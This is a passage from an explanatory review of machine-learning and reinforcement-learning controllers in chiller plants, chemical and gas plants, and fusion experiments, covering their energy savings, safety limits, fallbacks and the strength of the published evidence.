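5. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. In 5% of cycles, or about 14 times a day, it tries a promising but less certain one to gather new data.
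6. The plant's local control system checks the chosen settings against its own rules before passing them to the equipment.

The fourth and fifth steps allow for uncertainty. The ten networks have the same design but start from different random weights, so their predictions differ. Let μ be the average of their predictions and σ the standard deviation. For a measurement with an upper limit u, the controller keeps a combination only if μ + σ ≤ u. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C). A combination with a predicted maximum of 44.2 °F and a σ of 0.5 passes, while one at 44.6 °F with the same σ fails. The controller then normally chooses the combination with the lowest μ + σ for energy, which favours settings for which the networks' predictions are close together.

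BCOOLER had one minute to make each decision. If it used the whole minute, the settings in force were based on measurements between one and six minutes old. The chiller plant could tolerate this because BCOOLER only chose targets, which local controllers on the equipment then met.

Control returned automatically to the ordinary rules if BCOOLER produced no settings or if a measurement broke its limit by more than a tolerated amount. Staff at either company could also switch the controller off. Gamble and Gao list similar safeguards for Google's data centres, along with a gradual handover that prevents sudden changes in the equipment.

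### How much energy it saved

Gamble and Gao report that Google's controller improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later. They measured energy per unit of cooling and compared it with the plant's past performance. They credit the improvement to more training data, but a comparison with past performance can't separate the controller's effect from the effects of other changes at a site.

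Luo and colleagues ran a better test, in which BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller alternated days for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so the savings over an average chiller plant might have been larger.

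BCOOLER's savings also grew during the test. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data may explain this, but so may software fixes and cooler autumn weather. The same doubt applies to the rise from 12% to 30% at Google. BCOOLER saved least when the weather was hot and demand was high, because the equipment was then running near full capacity, leaving little to optimise. A site in a hot climate would probably save less than 9–13%.

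The safety evidence from these trials is a comparison with the old rule-based controller. BCOOLER kept within the 24 limits on measurements most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Luo and colleagues could guarantee only that it met the 59 limits on settings, because it never proposes a forbidden setting. Meeting the limits on measurements also depends on the weather and on whether the networks predict correctly.

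### What went wrong at the two sites

The most serious problem was that early versions of the neural networks ignored the settings they were supposed to choose. The old rules had always responded to a given situation the same way, so many settings hardly varied in the records. The networks learned to predict energy use from the state of the plant alone, and their average error still looked good. The σ margin does not protect against this, because ten networks that all ignore a setting all predict that it has no effect.

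Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing whether the networks' predictions reflected relationships that engineers already knew. For instance, running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy, so a network's prediction should change when the number of chillers changes. They put together a few dozen such checks and used the combined score as the main test for releasing a new model. They fixed the fault by giving the networks fewer inputs and training them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

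The team also had trouble with faulty sensors, which got stuck, jumped suddenly or gave physically implausible values. BCOOLER learned to compensate for some errors. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F and got water at exactly 45 °F.

This clever correction relied on the thermometer staying wrong. If a technician recalibrated it, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F, above the limit. BCOOLER retrained every day on all its data, but each day added only about 300 examples to a set of thousands, so the old correction could have lasted for some time. In the meantime, the building's own checks would have had to catch the error.

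Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted, and in some cycles no combination of settings satisfied them all. Others were so tight that the old controller routinely broke them. Luo and colleagues had to resolve these problems with Trane one by one.

BCOOLER also used hand-written rules, rather than its neural networks, to choose how many chillers to run. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so this choice meant looking much further ahead than 15 minutes.

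### What others have reported since

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) traces the industry's main benchmark to 2016, when Google announced a cut of up to 40% in cooling energy. It warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to other sites. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% figure in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. It also cites a 2025 result from Zhan and colleagues, who saved 14–21% in a working data centre with a controller trained on existing records.

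Sources differ on whether Google's data-centre controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the BCOOLER work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, and does not count the data-centre controller as reinforcement learning unless a public primary source rules out predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The distinction is fairly small, because a controller that predicts the next 15 minutes with a learned model and then picks the best settings is close to model predictive control.

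Newer research builds safety into the controller more directly. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a project in which the controller first learned by imitation and a separate step then corrected its commands. This led to far fewer temperature violations than penalising violations in the reward did, and still saved substantial power. Another project checked temperatures rack by rack instead of assuming the whole room was equally warm.

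Trust remains a problem. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) argues that operators of the largest supercomputers would be reluctant to rely on an opaque optimiser. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated test environment for liquid cooling, proposes introducing the controller gradually. Developers would first train the controller and its safety limits in simulation, then test it with real control hardware. Next, it would run in "shadow mode", reading live data and logging its decisions without applying them. Finally, it would take over in phases. Shadow mode is safe and needs few resources, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to the controller's decisions, which is what BCOOLER's early networks got wrong.

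### Three water tanks on a public 5G network

Yokogawa (2021) called the delay between the cloud and the plant a major obstacle to remote control, and announced a trial with DOCOMO to find out whether 5G could remove it. The plant was a training rig in which water flows through three tanks, one after another. The controller had to hold the water level in the lowest tank steady by adjusting three valves.

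The companies ran the trial from April 2021 to April 2022. According to Yokogawa (2022), a small industrial computer beside the tanks read the sensors and sent the values over DOCOMO's public 5G network. A controller in Yokogawa's cloud chose the valve positions, and the computer passed them on to the valves. The controller used FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa had also tried in a chemical plant. Unlike Google's controller, it set the valves directly, with no local controller in between to compensate for a late command.

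The engineers tested slow and fast control cycles on both 4G and 5G. They report that with 5G there was less delay, the water overshot its target by less, and the loop could run with a control period as short as 0.2 seconds. The advantage over 4G was clearest with fast cycles, as one would expect, since a delay of 0.1 seconds, for example, is 2% of a five-second control period but half of a 0.2-second one.

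Yokogawa and DOCOMO published no delays in milliseconds and no figures for the overshoot, so nobody can calculate how much margin the loop had. It is unclear how far the signals travelled, because the 2021 plan included servers close to mobile users to shorten the trip, but the equipment list for the finished trial mentions only Yokogawa's cloud platform. The companies also did not say whether they retrained the controller for each network. A controller trained with 4G's longer delay might have overshot less on 4G, just as the best gain for the one-state plant in the previous section changed once the simulator included the delay.

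A working 0.2-second cycle also provides little evidence of how the loop copes with bursts of lost packets. Yokogawa reported neither a loss rate nor a test in which the connection failed. The companies left long-term communication reliability for later demonstrations in customers' plants.

DOCOMO has since worked on making the delay more predictable. Keio University (2026) and DOCOMO demonstrated remote control of a robot over commercial 5G, with force feedback to the human operator. They used Configured Grant, which reserves times for a device to transmit without first requesting permission from the network. This should reduce the variation in delay that shared networks cause. A person controlled the robot, so the demonstration is evidence about the network but not about learned controllers.

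### A small network nearby and a large one far away

When the cloud is too slow and the local computer too weak, a designer can use both. In *Controllers for Edge-Cloud Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhu, Ganguli and colleagues study a plant with two neural networks that estimate its state from sensor data such as camera images. A small network on an edge device (a computer at the plant) gives a quick, rough estimate, and a larger one in the cloud gives a better estimate later. The controller itself is a linear rule that turns the estimates into commands.

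Their example is a model racing car with a control period of 20 milliseconds. The edge estimate takes 5 milliseconds and the cloud estimate 15. Each period therefore has three parts. For the first 5 milliseconds, the car follows the command from the previous cloud estimate. It then follows the command from the new edge estimate for 10 milliseconds, and the command from the new cloud estimate for the last 5. In symbols,

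x(k+1) = A·x(k) + Γ₃·u₂(k−1) + Γ₁·u₁(k) + Γ₂·u₂(k)

where u₁ is the edge command, u₂ is the cloud command, and the Γ terms reflect how long each command is in force. Zhu and colleagues choose the gains with a standard method that balances deviations against control effort.

They judged safety by the size of the reachable set, the set of all states the car can reach. A larger set is more likely to include a dangerous state. They added random errors to the estimates, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the edge and 0.2 for the cloud, then simulated 10,000 runs of ten periods for each arrangement. The table gives the largest values of the car's two state variables and of the command u₁.

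| Arrangement | Largest x₁ | Largest x₂ | Largest command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge only | 51.10 | 229.94 | 326.03 |
| Cloud only | 28.05 | 106.28 | 54.99 |
| Both | 22.65 | 89.06 | 141.27 |
| Both, with a slower edge and a faster cloud | 20.33 | 73.65 | 31.05 |
| No delay and no errors | 19.15 | 58.96 | 27.19 |

The cloud alone beats the edge alone on every measure, so in this example accuracy matters more than saving 10 milliseconds. Using both cuts the largest x₂ by another 16%, but the largest command is 2.6 times as big as with the cloud alone, because the controller also reacts to the rough estimates. In the fourth arrangement, the cloud estimate arrives after 9 milliseconds instead of 15. The car then relies on the rough estimate for less time, and the largest command falls by 78%. Zhu and colleagues did not test the faster cloud by itself, so it is unclear how much the edge network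 still contributes.

These numbers are useful mainly for comparing arrangements. The paper starts the car at zero and mentions no target or disturbance. A linear loop like this would then never move, so the description must leave out some input. The simulated errors also follow a normal distribution, which has no maximum, so more runs would eventually produce larger values. The table therefore records the worst cases in a sample of 0.2-second runs and does not establish a bound.

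Zhu and colleagues also left to future work the problem of choosing the best size for the neural network in the cloud. A smaller network would answer sooner but less accurately, and the best size depends on how the two effects balance. They varied the delays but kept the errors fixed. They did not consider lost data or cloud delays longer than one control period.

### Delay, plant speed and a broken link

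If the trip to the cloud and back takes 0.1 seconds, it lasts one three-thousandth of a cycle for the cooling controllers and half of the shortest cycle in the 5G trial. For the racing car it lasts five cycles, which is outside the model that Zhu and colleagues used. Official guidance on AI in industrial plants warns about the delay that the cloud adds, and that delay matters much more for the car than for the chillers.

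Counting the delay in cycles can mislead, because sampling a slow tank fifty times a second would raise the count without making the tank harder to control. The difficulty depends on how far the plant can move during the delay. If deviations grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a time T, a delay of τ lets them grow by a factor of e^(τ/T) before the controller can respond. A one-minute delay allows growth of about 11% if T is ten minutes, but more than sevenfold growth if T is 30 seconds. BCOOLER's delay was mostly its own computing time, so moving it from the cloud to the basement would have shortened the delay very little.

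A broken link is also easiest to handle in a slow plant with local controllers. A chiller that misses one set of instructions can keep its last temperature target for another five minutes. Gamble and Gao list constant communication with the cloud and a return to local rules among their safeguards, but don't say how long the link must be down before the local rules take over. In the BCOOLER trials, the old rules ran the plant every second day, so staff knew the fallback worked. After years of uninterrupted AI control, those rules could be out of date when the plant needs them.

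Yokogawa described no fallback for the water tanks. The obvious one is a PID controller on the computer beside the rig, since Yokogawa notes that PID can control these tanks, though they settle more slowly. The computer would need a rule for when to take over. With commands arriving five times a second, it would have to tolerate a brief gap but act before a tank overflows.

The racing car has a partial fallback because the edge network keeps working when the cloud is unavailable. But the controller's gains assume that a cloud command will arrive in every period, so the car would need a second set of gains for driving without one. It would also need a larger safety margin than normal operation requires, because the largest x₂ in the simulations was 2.6 times as large with the edge alone as with both networks.

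## Chemical and gas plants under reinforcement learning

FKDPP, the algorithm that controlled the water tanks in the 5G trial, has also controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa has since taken the algorithm to a gas plant in Saudi Arabia and built it into its standard control system, so many plants can now buy it. The Yokkaichi column is the main precedent for that product.

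### Two valves that operators set by hand

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as some of the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so separating them takes a lot of heat. The Yokkaichi column gets this heat from waste heat and steam. Operators had to use as little steam as possible while keeping the liquid in the column at a steady level, because swings in the level can spoil the product. Rain or snow could upset the column by suddenly cooling the air around it.

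Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored, reports that operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with their ordinary control system and with advanced process control, which uses a model of the process to choose targets for PID loops. A PID loop drives one measurement to one target, so it cannot follow a goal like "as much waste heat as possible". Model predictive control can, in principle, handle several valves and an energy goal. The companies published no comparison with a well-tuned predictive controller, so one might have worked here too.

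The learned controller sets the valve positions directly rather than through a PID loop. Yokogawa (2022) lists the equipment for the first live run, including software that exchanges data with the plant's control system over OPC, a common industrial standard. This suggests that the learned controller ran on a separate computer. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) describes the same kind of link. The companies have not said how often the controller updates the valves, but a one-second delay can hardly matter on a column that people used to adjust four times an hour.

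### How FKDPP chooses a command

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST) developed factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP) in 2018. Most of the method appears in Cui's NAIST thesis on robots, *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States* (2017).

The controller chooses from a finite list of commands, which for a valve might include "open by 1%" and "close by 5%". It gives each command a a score in each state s, called the action preference Ψ(s, a). To calculate the score, it compares the situation with examples stored during training:

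Ψ(s, a) = α₁·k(x₁, (s, a)) + α₂·k(x₂, (s, a)) + … + α_N·k(x_N, (s, a))

Each x is a stored pair of a state and a command. The kernel k measures how similar two pairs are. In Cui's tests, it equals 1 for identical pairs and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The weights α come from training.

In each round of training, the controller tries commands, collects the rewards and revises its scores:

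new Ψ(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) + r + γ·M(s′) − M(s)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and M is the average score in a state, weighted towards the better commands. The factor γ, which was 0.95 in Cui's tests, makes later rewards count slightly less. A command's score rises if its reward and the state it leads to are better than the average for s. The algorithm then refits the weights α to the new scores.

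The probability of choosing a command is proportional to exp(η·Ψ), where Ψ is the command's score. Suppose the scores for closing a valve, leaving it alone and opening it are 3, 1 and 0. With η = 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. With η = 0.1, they are about 39%, 32% and 29%. A small η therefore makes the policy (the rule for choosing commands) change gradually as the scores build up over many rounds. Gradual change helps because the training data come from states that the previous policy visited. A sudden change would take the controller into states where it has no data and its scores are little better than guesses.

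Cui tested the effect of these gradual changes on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. With 40 joints, the method succeeded in 77% of cases. Two other kernel methods, which did not limit policy changes in the same way, succeeded in 22% and 2%. Cui's method also needed little memory, because it stored a new example only when the existing ones could not represent it. For a five-joint arm it kept about 164 examples, while a fixed grid with nine points per joint would have needed over 1.2 million.

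The "factorial" part of FKDPP deals with the number of possible commands. If a plant has 20 valves and each has five possible moves, there are about 95 trillion combinations. FKDPP treats the valves separately, so it has only 100 moves to score. At Yokkaichi this probably made little difference, because two valves with five moves each have only 25 combinations.

*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested a related algorithm on a simulated chemical plant. The algorithm performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller without being given a model of the plant. However, it had to learn in a simulator, which is itself a model and could often be used for model predictive control instead.

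Yokogawa's Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that the algorithm needs only about 30 learning trials, which he credited to the company's knowledge of plant control. But a trial can contain many steps. Cui's five-joint test used 50 rounds of five runs, with 100 steps per run, for a total of 25,000 steps.

### What a kernel controller shows about neural networks

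FKDPP's policy is a weighted sum of similarities to stored examples, not a deep neural network. Cui's thesis lists combining the method with deep reinforcement learning as an open issue. The commercial version may differ from the one in the research papers, but its name still includes the word "kernel". The Yokkaichi column is therefore evidence that a controller trained by reinforcement learning can run a real plant for years, but it is not direct evidence that a neural network controller can.

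Neural networks may still help prepare the controller. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) includes a diagram of Yokogawa's later service that shows two years of plant records going into a data-driven simulator, with deep learning among the labels. If a neural network simulates the plant, its errors can distort what the controller learns in training, even though the controller itself uses kernels.

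The two kinds of controller also behave differently in unfamiliar states. With the kernel that Cui used, a state unlike every stored example has similarities close to zero, so every command scores close to zero and the scores give no basis for choosing one. The calculation that decides whether to store a new example also measures how unfamiliar a state is, so engineers could use it to trigger an alarm. Yokogawa's announcements do not mention such an alarm. An ordinary neural network has no equivalent measure built in, and can score one command far above the others in a state unlike its training data.

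The companies' methods for testing the controller and limiting what it could do carry over to neural networks, because these methods did not depend on kernels.

### From the simulator to live valves

The controller learned in a simulator called OmegaLand. Yokogawa says engineers built the model of the column from design information, while Control Global mentions plant data. The engineers may well have used both.

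One of the main dangers of reinforcement learning is that a policy can get worse during training. Learning in a simulator avoids this danger because engineers can discard a bad update and choose which version to install. Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara (2021) explain in *Cautious Policy Programming* that even algorithms that discourage large changes do not guarantee an improvement at every update. Their algorithm mixes the new policy with the old one and calculates how much of the new one to use.

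Choosing the training settings also takes time. In *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, Zhu, Takami, Kanokogi and colleagues (2022) say that much of the work of setting up such an algorithm is trial and error. They designed a method that keeps improving even with poorly chosen settings, and tested it on the simulated vinyl acetate plant.

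At Yokkaichi, engineers next compared the controller's choices with past operating data, especially from times when problems had occurred. They then ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the team retrained it.

For about six months, operators read the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. This gave better evidence than the shadow mode proposed for data-centre cooling, because the column responded to the recommendations that operators entered. But the team could not see how the column would have responded to the ones they rejected. Once the controller ran by itself, it could also carry out commands that operators would have rejected.

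The controller took over the valves on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days. ENEOS reports no manual takeover and no product outside specification. During the run, operators phoned a manager several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Six months of review had evidently not prepared them for everything it did. The calls also suggest that some operators felt they needed permission to stop it, which is acceptable on a slow column but would be dangerous on a plant that can get out of control in seconds.

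### Limits, interlocks and taking back control

To keep the column safe, the team restricted the learned controller with rule-based limits and left the existing alarms and interlocks in service, rather than relying on training. An interlock blocks an operation unless certain conditions hold, whatever command the controller sends. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS, said that the AI model was "never the only safety barrier".

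There was a good technical reason for this. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints as a major remaining challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. A penalty in the reward discourages violations but does not rule them out. A fixed limit on a valve's position keeps the valve within its range, but like BCOOLER's limits on settings, it can't guarantee how the plant will respond, in this case that the liquid level will stay within its limits.

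Operators can switch the AI off and return to what they call normal operation. For these two valves, that meant setting them by hand, since the plant had no working automatic controller for them. The fallback therefore depends on operators keeping that skill, and after more than four years some may never have run the column by hand in a storm. Regular practice would help, as would a simple automatic controller that could hold the column steady by using more steam than necessary.

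Yokogawa says the companies planned responses to AI malfunctions and set up a system for dealing with them, but it doesn't describe either. It also doesn't report any test with a broken data link or a stuck level sensor. A stuck sensor is the harder case because the learned controller would keep sending plausible valve settings while the real level moved away from its target.

### The 40% steam saving and the rest of the record

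After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and continued for almost a year. The outside temperature varied by about 40 °C over the year without causing problems, and steam use and the related CO₂ emissions were 40% lower than under manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that ENEOS Materials had officially adopted the controller.

A footnote gives the baseline as the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level", which may be only part of the steam the column uses. If the column used ten tonnes an hour, including two to keep the level steady, a 40% saving would be 0.8 tonnes an hour, or 8% of the total. Yokogawa gave no tonnages, so the overall saving is unknown.

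The comparison is also weaker than the one in the BCOOLER trials, where the old and new controllers ran on alternate days. Yokogawa compared the learned controller with earlier manual operation and did not explain how it allowed for changes in the weather, feedstock or production rate. Some saving is plausible, because operators who could not watch the column constantly had good reason to use extra steam as a precaution. But the 40% figure is best treated as the companies' estimate for one task on one column.

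Yokogawa's accounts also conflict on which controller ran during that year. The 2023 announcement cites as evidence of robustness that the same AI model could remain in use after changes to the plant during the shutdown. But *"A world's first" is now routine* says that a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Perhaps the old model could have continued but the team had a better one ready. In that case, the 35-day run and most of the year-long test used different versions, and their records cannot simply be combined.

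Staff said the controller kept the level within 5% of its target and that they wanted to get this down to 2%. They were already working on another model and planned to return to the current one if the new one failed. Sakura said in 2026 that the system had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. This is much stronger evidence of everyday reliability than the original 35 days, which were too few to show much about rare failures.

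Almost all of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in the result. Sakura was speaking at Yokogawa's user conference. NAIST's Takamitsu Matsubara praised the trial, but he helped to develop the algorithm. A Japanese government programme for industrial safety subsidised the first test, which is not the same as auditing it. Yokogawa cites a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics to support its claim to be the first to adopt reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant, but the search provides no evidence about steam or safety. An independent engineer would need the valve positions, levels and steam flows from before and after the change to check the main results.

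### Several controllers at a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger project at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. According to Le Fil IA, several coordinated AI controllers run the plant's acid gas removal unit. Such a unit washes natural gas with a solution of amines, chemicals that absorb hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. Steam then heats the solution to drive off those gases so that the plant can reuse the solution.

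Circulating less solution saves steam and pumping power, but circulating too little leaves toxic hydrogen sulphide in the product. The controllers face a trade-off similar to the one at Yokkaichi, but with a more dangerous substance. Early measurements showed that amine and steam use fell by 10–15% and electricity use by about 5%. Le Fil IA notes that these figures came before a detailed evaluation and gives no baseline for them.

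Several controllers in one plant can disturb one another, a problem that Yokkaichi did not have. When one changes the flow of solution, another may respond to the change in a way that disturbs the first. Together they might make the plant oscillate even if each works well alone. Operators would also find it harder to take over from several controllers at once, or to switch off only one, because the others' learned behavior may depend on it. Yokogawa planned the deployment in three phases, which allows some of these effects to show up before every controller is in service.

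### From a special project to a menu item

Yokogawa gradually made the algorithm easier to buy. In February 2023, it launched a service for its e-RT3 edge controllers, small industrial computers that run beside the plant (Yokogawa, 2023). It said that people without AI expertise could create and install a control model. Yokogawa later made AI control a standard function of its main control system with CENTUM R7.02, which went on sale on 19 November 2026.

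Running the AI block in the field control station removes the OPC link that the Yokkaichi trial used, along with its delays and failures. It also leaves less separation between the AI and the rest of the control system. Operators monitor the block on the same screens as their PID loops. Yokogawa also offers a separate safety control station, which it describes as the last line of defence and says meets safety integrity level 3, the second-strictest of four levels. If the owner has installed this station and set the right limits, it can act even if the AI block and the field control station both fail.

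R7.02 also includes AI Estimation, which calculates a quantity such as product concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows. It runs on a separate station and shows how much each measurement contributed to the result. If engineers use this result as an input for AI Control, the control loop depends on a network link again, and any error in the estimate reaches AI Control as a wrong measurement.

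The bigger change is that the checking now falls to the plant's owner. Yokogawa has installed over 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, and its customers no longer need a special integration project to add AI control. The new system still trains controllers in a simulator, and the owner evaluates the result before using it. But the software does not come with the 18 months of joint work done at Yokkaichi, including six months of operator review, and an owner in a hurry could shorten that process.

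ENEOS, the customer, is also more cautious than the inventor about where to use FKDPP. Kanokogi said in 2022 that FKDPP could handle most kinds of control, including loops that PID already runs. Sakura said that ENEOS did not want to replace PID or advanced process control where they work well, and looked for a task that still needed frequent manual action. ENEOS's approach is better for most plants, for the same reasons that favour PID control on the heated tank.

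### Evonik's system only advises

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, uses AI on a similar separation, but its operators still control the valves. Its COMPAS system runs at plants in Marl and Antwerp. Among other uses, it helps produce 1-butene, which must be separated from hydrocarbons similar to those in the Yokkaichi column. In a November 2026 article, Evonik explains that the system shows recommendations on a dashboard and the operator makes the final decision. If COMPAS fails or loses its data connection, the plant keeps running on its existing controls.

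The team first built a physical simulation of the process and checked it against operating data. It then simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results. The simulation takes hours to find a good way of running the plant, while the trained models take seconds. The simulated scenarios also cover unusual conditions missing from the plant's records, but the AI models learn to reproduce any error in the simulation.

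In its own magazine, Evonik reports about 6% less steam per unit of product and at least 8.8% lower CO₂ emissions in the first applications, and expects savings of 9–18% in the long term. The 6% refers to all the steam used to make each tonne of product, while the 40% at Yokkaichi refers to the steam used to keep a level steady. The difference is therefore not evidence that advice saves less than direct control.

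Part of the saving comes from running closer to the limits on product quality. Plants like these usually use more energy than necessary to keep the product within specification, and COMPAS shows operators how much of the excess they can cut. Operators can ignore a recommendation they distrust, but they can't quickly check it because the full simulation would take hours.

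## Fusion machines and accelerators: learned control faster than an operator

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas that can be hotter than the core of the sun. A disturbance in a tokamak can get out of control in a few thousandths of a second, whereas an operator at Evonik has minutes to consider a recommendation. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (Hale, 2026) quotes a Princeton researcher who says that even a very focused operator needs seconds to respond. Conventional automatic controllers already do this work, so a learned controller takes no decisions away from a person, but nobody can check its commands before they reach the machine.

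### A neural network in charge of 19 magnet coils

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes the first such controller for a tokamak's magnets. The team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, tested it on TCV, the centre's research tokamak. A single neural network replaced a set of PID loops and a separate calculation of the plasma's shape. It read 92 magnetic and current measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

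Tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat better but tend to drift up or down. In the hardest test, the drift had a growth rate above 1.4 kHz, so a deviation doubled about every half millisecond and grew by about 15% per control period. This is close to the growth in the one-state plant with a = 1.2. By the same arithmetic, no controller of the form u = −K·x could stabilize the plasma with a delay of seven periods, or 0.7 milliseconds. A real plasma has many more states, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it rules out a controller in a distant cloud.

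Other processing took half of each 100-microsecond period, which left 50 microseconds for the neural network. The team kept the network small enough for the processor's fast memory and timed every version before using it. A larger network with a memory of past measurements evaluated the smaller network's commands during training but never ran on the machine.

Training took one to three days on 5,000 parallel copies of a simulator. The team took several steps to narrow the gap between simulator and machine:

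- They added delays, noise and voltage errors based on TCV data, and the network always acted on the previous step's measurements. It therefore could not learn a rule that works only without delay.
- They varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile from run to run without telling the network the values.
- They penalised states that the simulator was known to model badly, and ended some runs that reached them.
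- They discouraged coil currents near zero, because TCV's power supplies could get stuck when a current changed direction. The network learned to raise the voltage at those moments.

The network then ran on TCV without further tuning. In a basic test lasting about a second, its typical error was 0.62 kA in plasma current and 0.75 cm in shape, within the goals of 5 kA and 2 cm. It also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Some quantities stayed slightly off target, as the heated tank does under proportional control. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) applied the PID remedy by giving the network the accumulated error as an input, which substantially reduced the lasting error in plasma current.

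A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed it over to the network after 87 milliseconds. In training, the team ended any simulated run that broke operating limits, so the network learned to avoid those limits, but nothing in it enforced them. Degrave and colleagues say their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses. For a machine that can't tolerate certain disruptions, they advise adding a simpler fallback controller or an interlock. They describe no such fallback for their own tests, so TCV's ability to survive a disruption was probably part of its protection.

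Learned controllers later ran on other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that a learned controller reached its targets from the first discharge at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. (A discharge, or shot, is one run of the plasma.) But *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026), which tested a new neural controller on TCV, still lists routine use as future work.

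### How PACMAN passes a prediction to the machine

PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning) mostly adjusts a plasma's heating and gas supply and leaves the fastest magnetic control to other software. Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) and Princeton University developed it for DIII-D, and PPPL announced it in a release that Targeted News Service carried on 3 September 2026. Researchers had usually built learned controllers for fusion one at a time, and PACMAN gives them a shared framework for doing so. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes the framework in detail.

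Each cycle begins with an input block that gathers the latest measurements and checks for temperatures at or below zero, time stamps that are too old and shape calculations that failed to converge. A model block then estimates what the plasma is doing or will do next, often with a neural network. A controller block turns the estimates into commands, and an output block checks them for conflicts and limits each one to a permitted range. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports that users set these minimums and maximums. The commands then go to lower-level software, which has its own limits and can reject a request for too much power.

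Models in the model block cannot exchange results with each other, and neither can controllers in the controller block. Any two that need to cooperate must be packaged as one. This separation makes it easier to add a new controller, but it exists only in the software, so controllers can still disturb each other through the plasma. The output block checks only for conflicting commands to the same equipment. The coordinated controllers at Fadhili could disturb each other in a similar way.

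If an essential measurement fails, the controller that needs it issues no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands, PACMAN cancels both and informs the operators. Rothstein and colleagues call this approach naive and admit that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest adding a default response, such as a controlled shutdown of the plasma. They don't say whether the equipment holds its last setting when no command arrives, which can matter a great deal, as it can with lost packets.

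PACMAN is designed for a cycle time of 5 to 50 milliseconds, and Hale reports that a cycle typically takes about 20 milliseconds. Rothstein and colleagues consider it too slow to control the vertical drift that the TCV network controlled, because such drift can develop in less than a millisecond.

### Five experiments at DIII-D

The experiments used the framework in different ways. The last column gives the cycle time stated in the paper or, if the paper doesn't state one, the researchers' target.

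| What the learned part did | Equipment controlled | Time to run the model | Cycle or target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose heating power to reach a pressure target and create insulating layers in the plasma | Particle beams, microwaves | 0.8 ms | 50 ms |
| Estimated the risk of a tearing mode, an instability in the magnetic field | Microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms | Under 10 ms |
| Forecast bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | None directly | 0.2 ms | 2 ms |
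| Detected waves driven by fast particles | Particle beams | 0.65 ms | About 5 ms |
| Represented the plasma in a form suited to model predictive control of density and rotation | Particle beams, microwaves, gas | 15 ms | 20 ms |

Only the first experiment used reinforcement learning to choose the commands. Based on the state of the plasma, one neural network selected which of three others should set the heating power, within fixed limits. In the wave experiment, a learned detector supplied the input to an ordinary proportional rule, which adjusted the beam power. Engineers can inspect such a rule and limit how fast it changes the power, but it still sends the wrong command if the detector is wrong.

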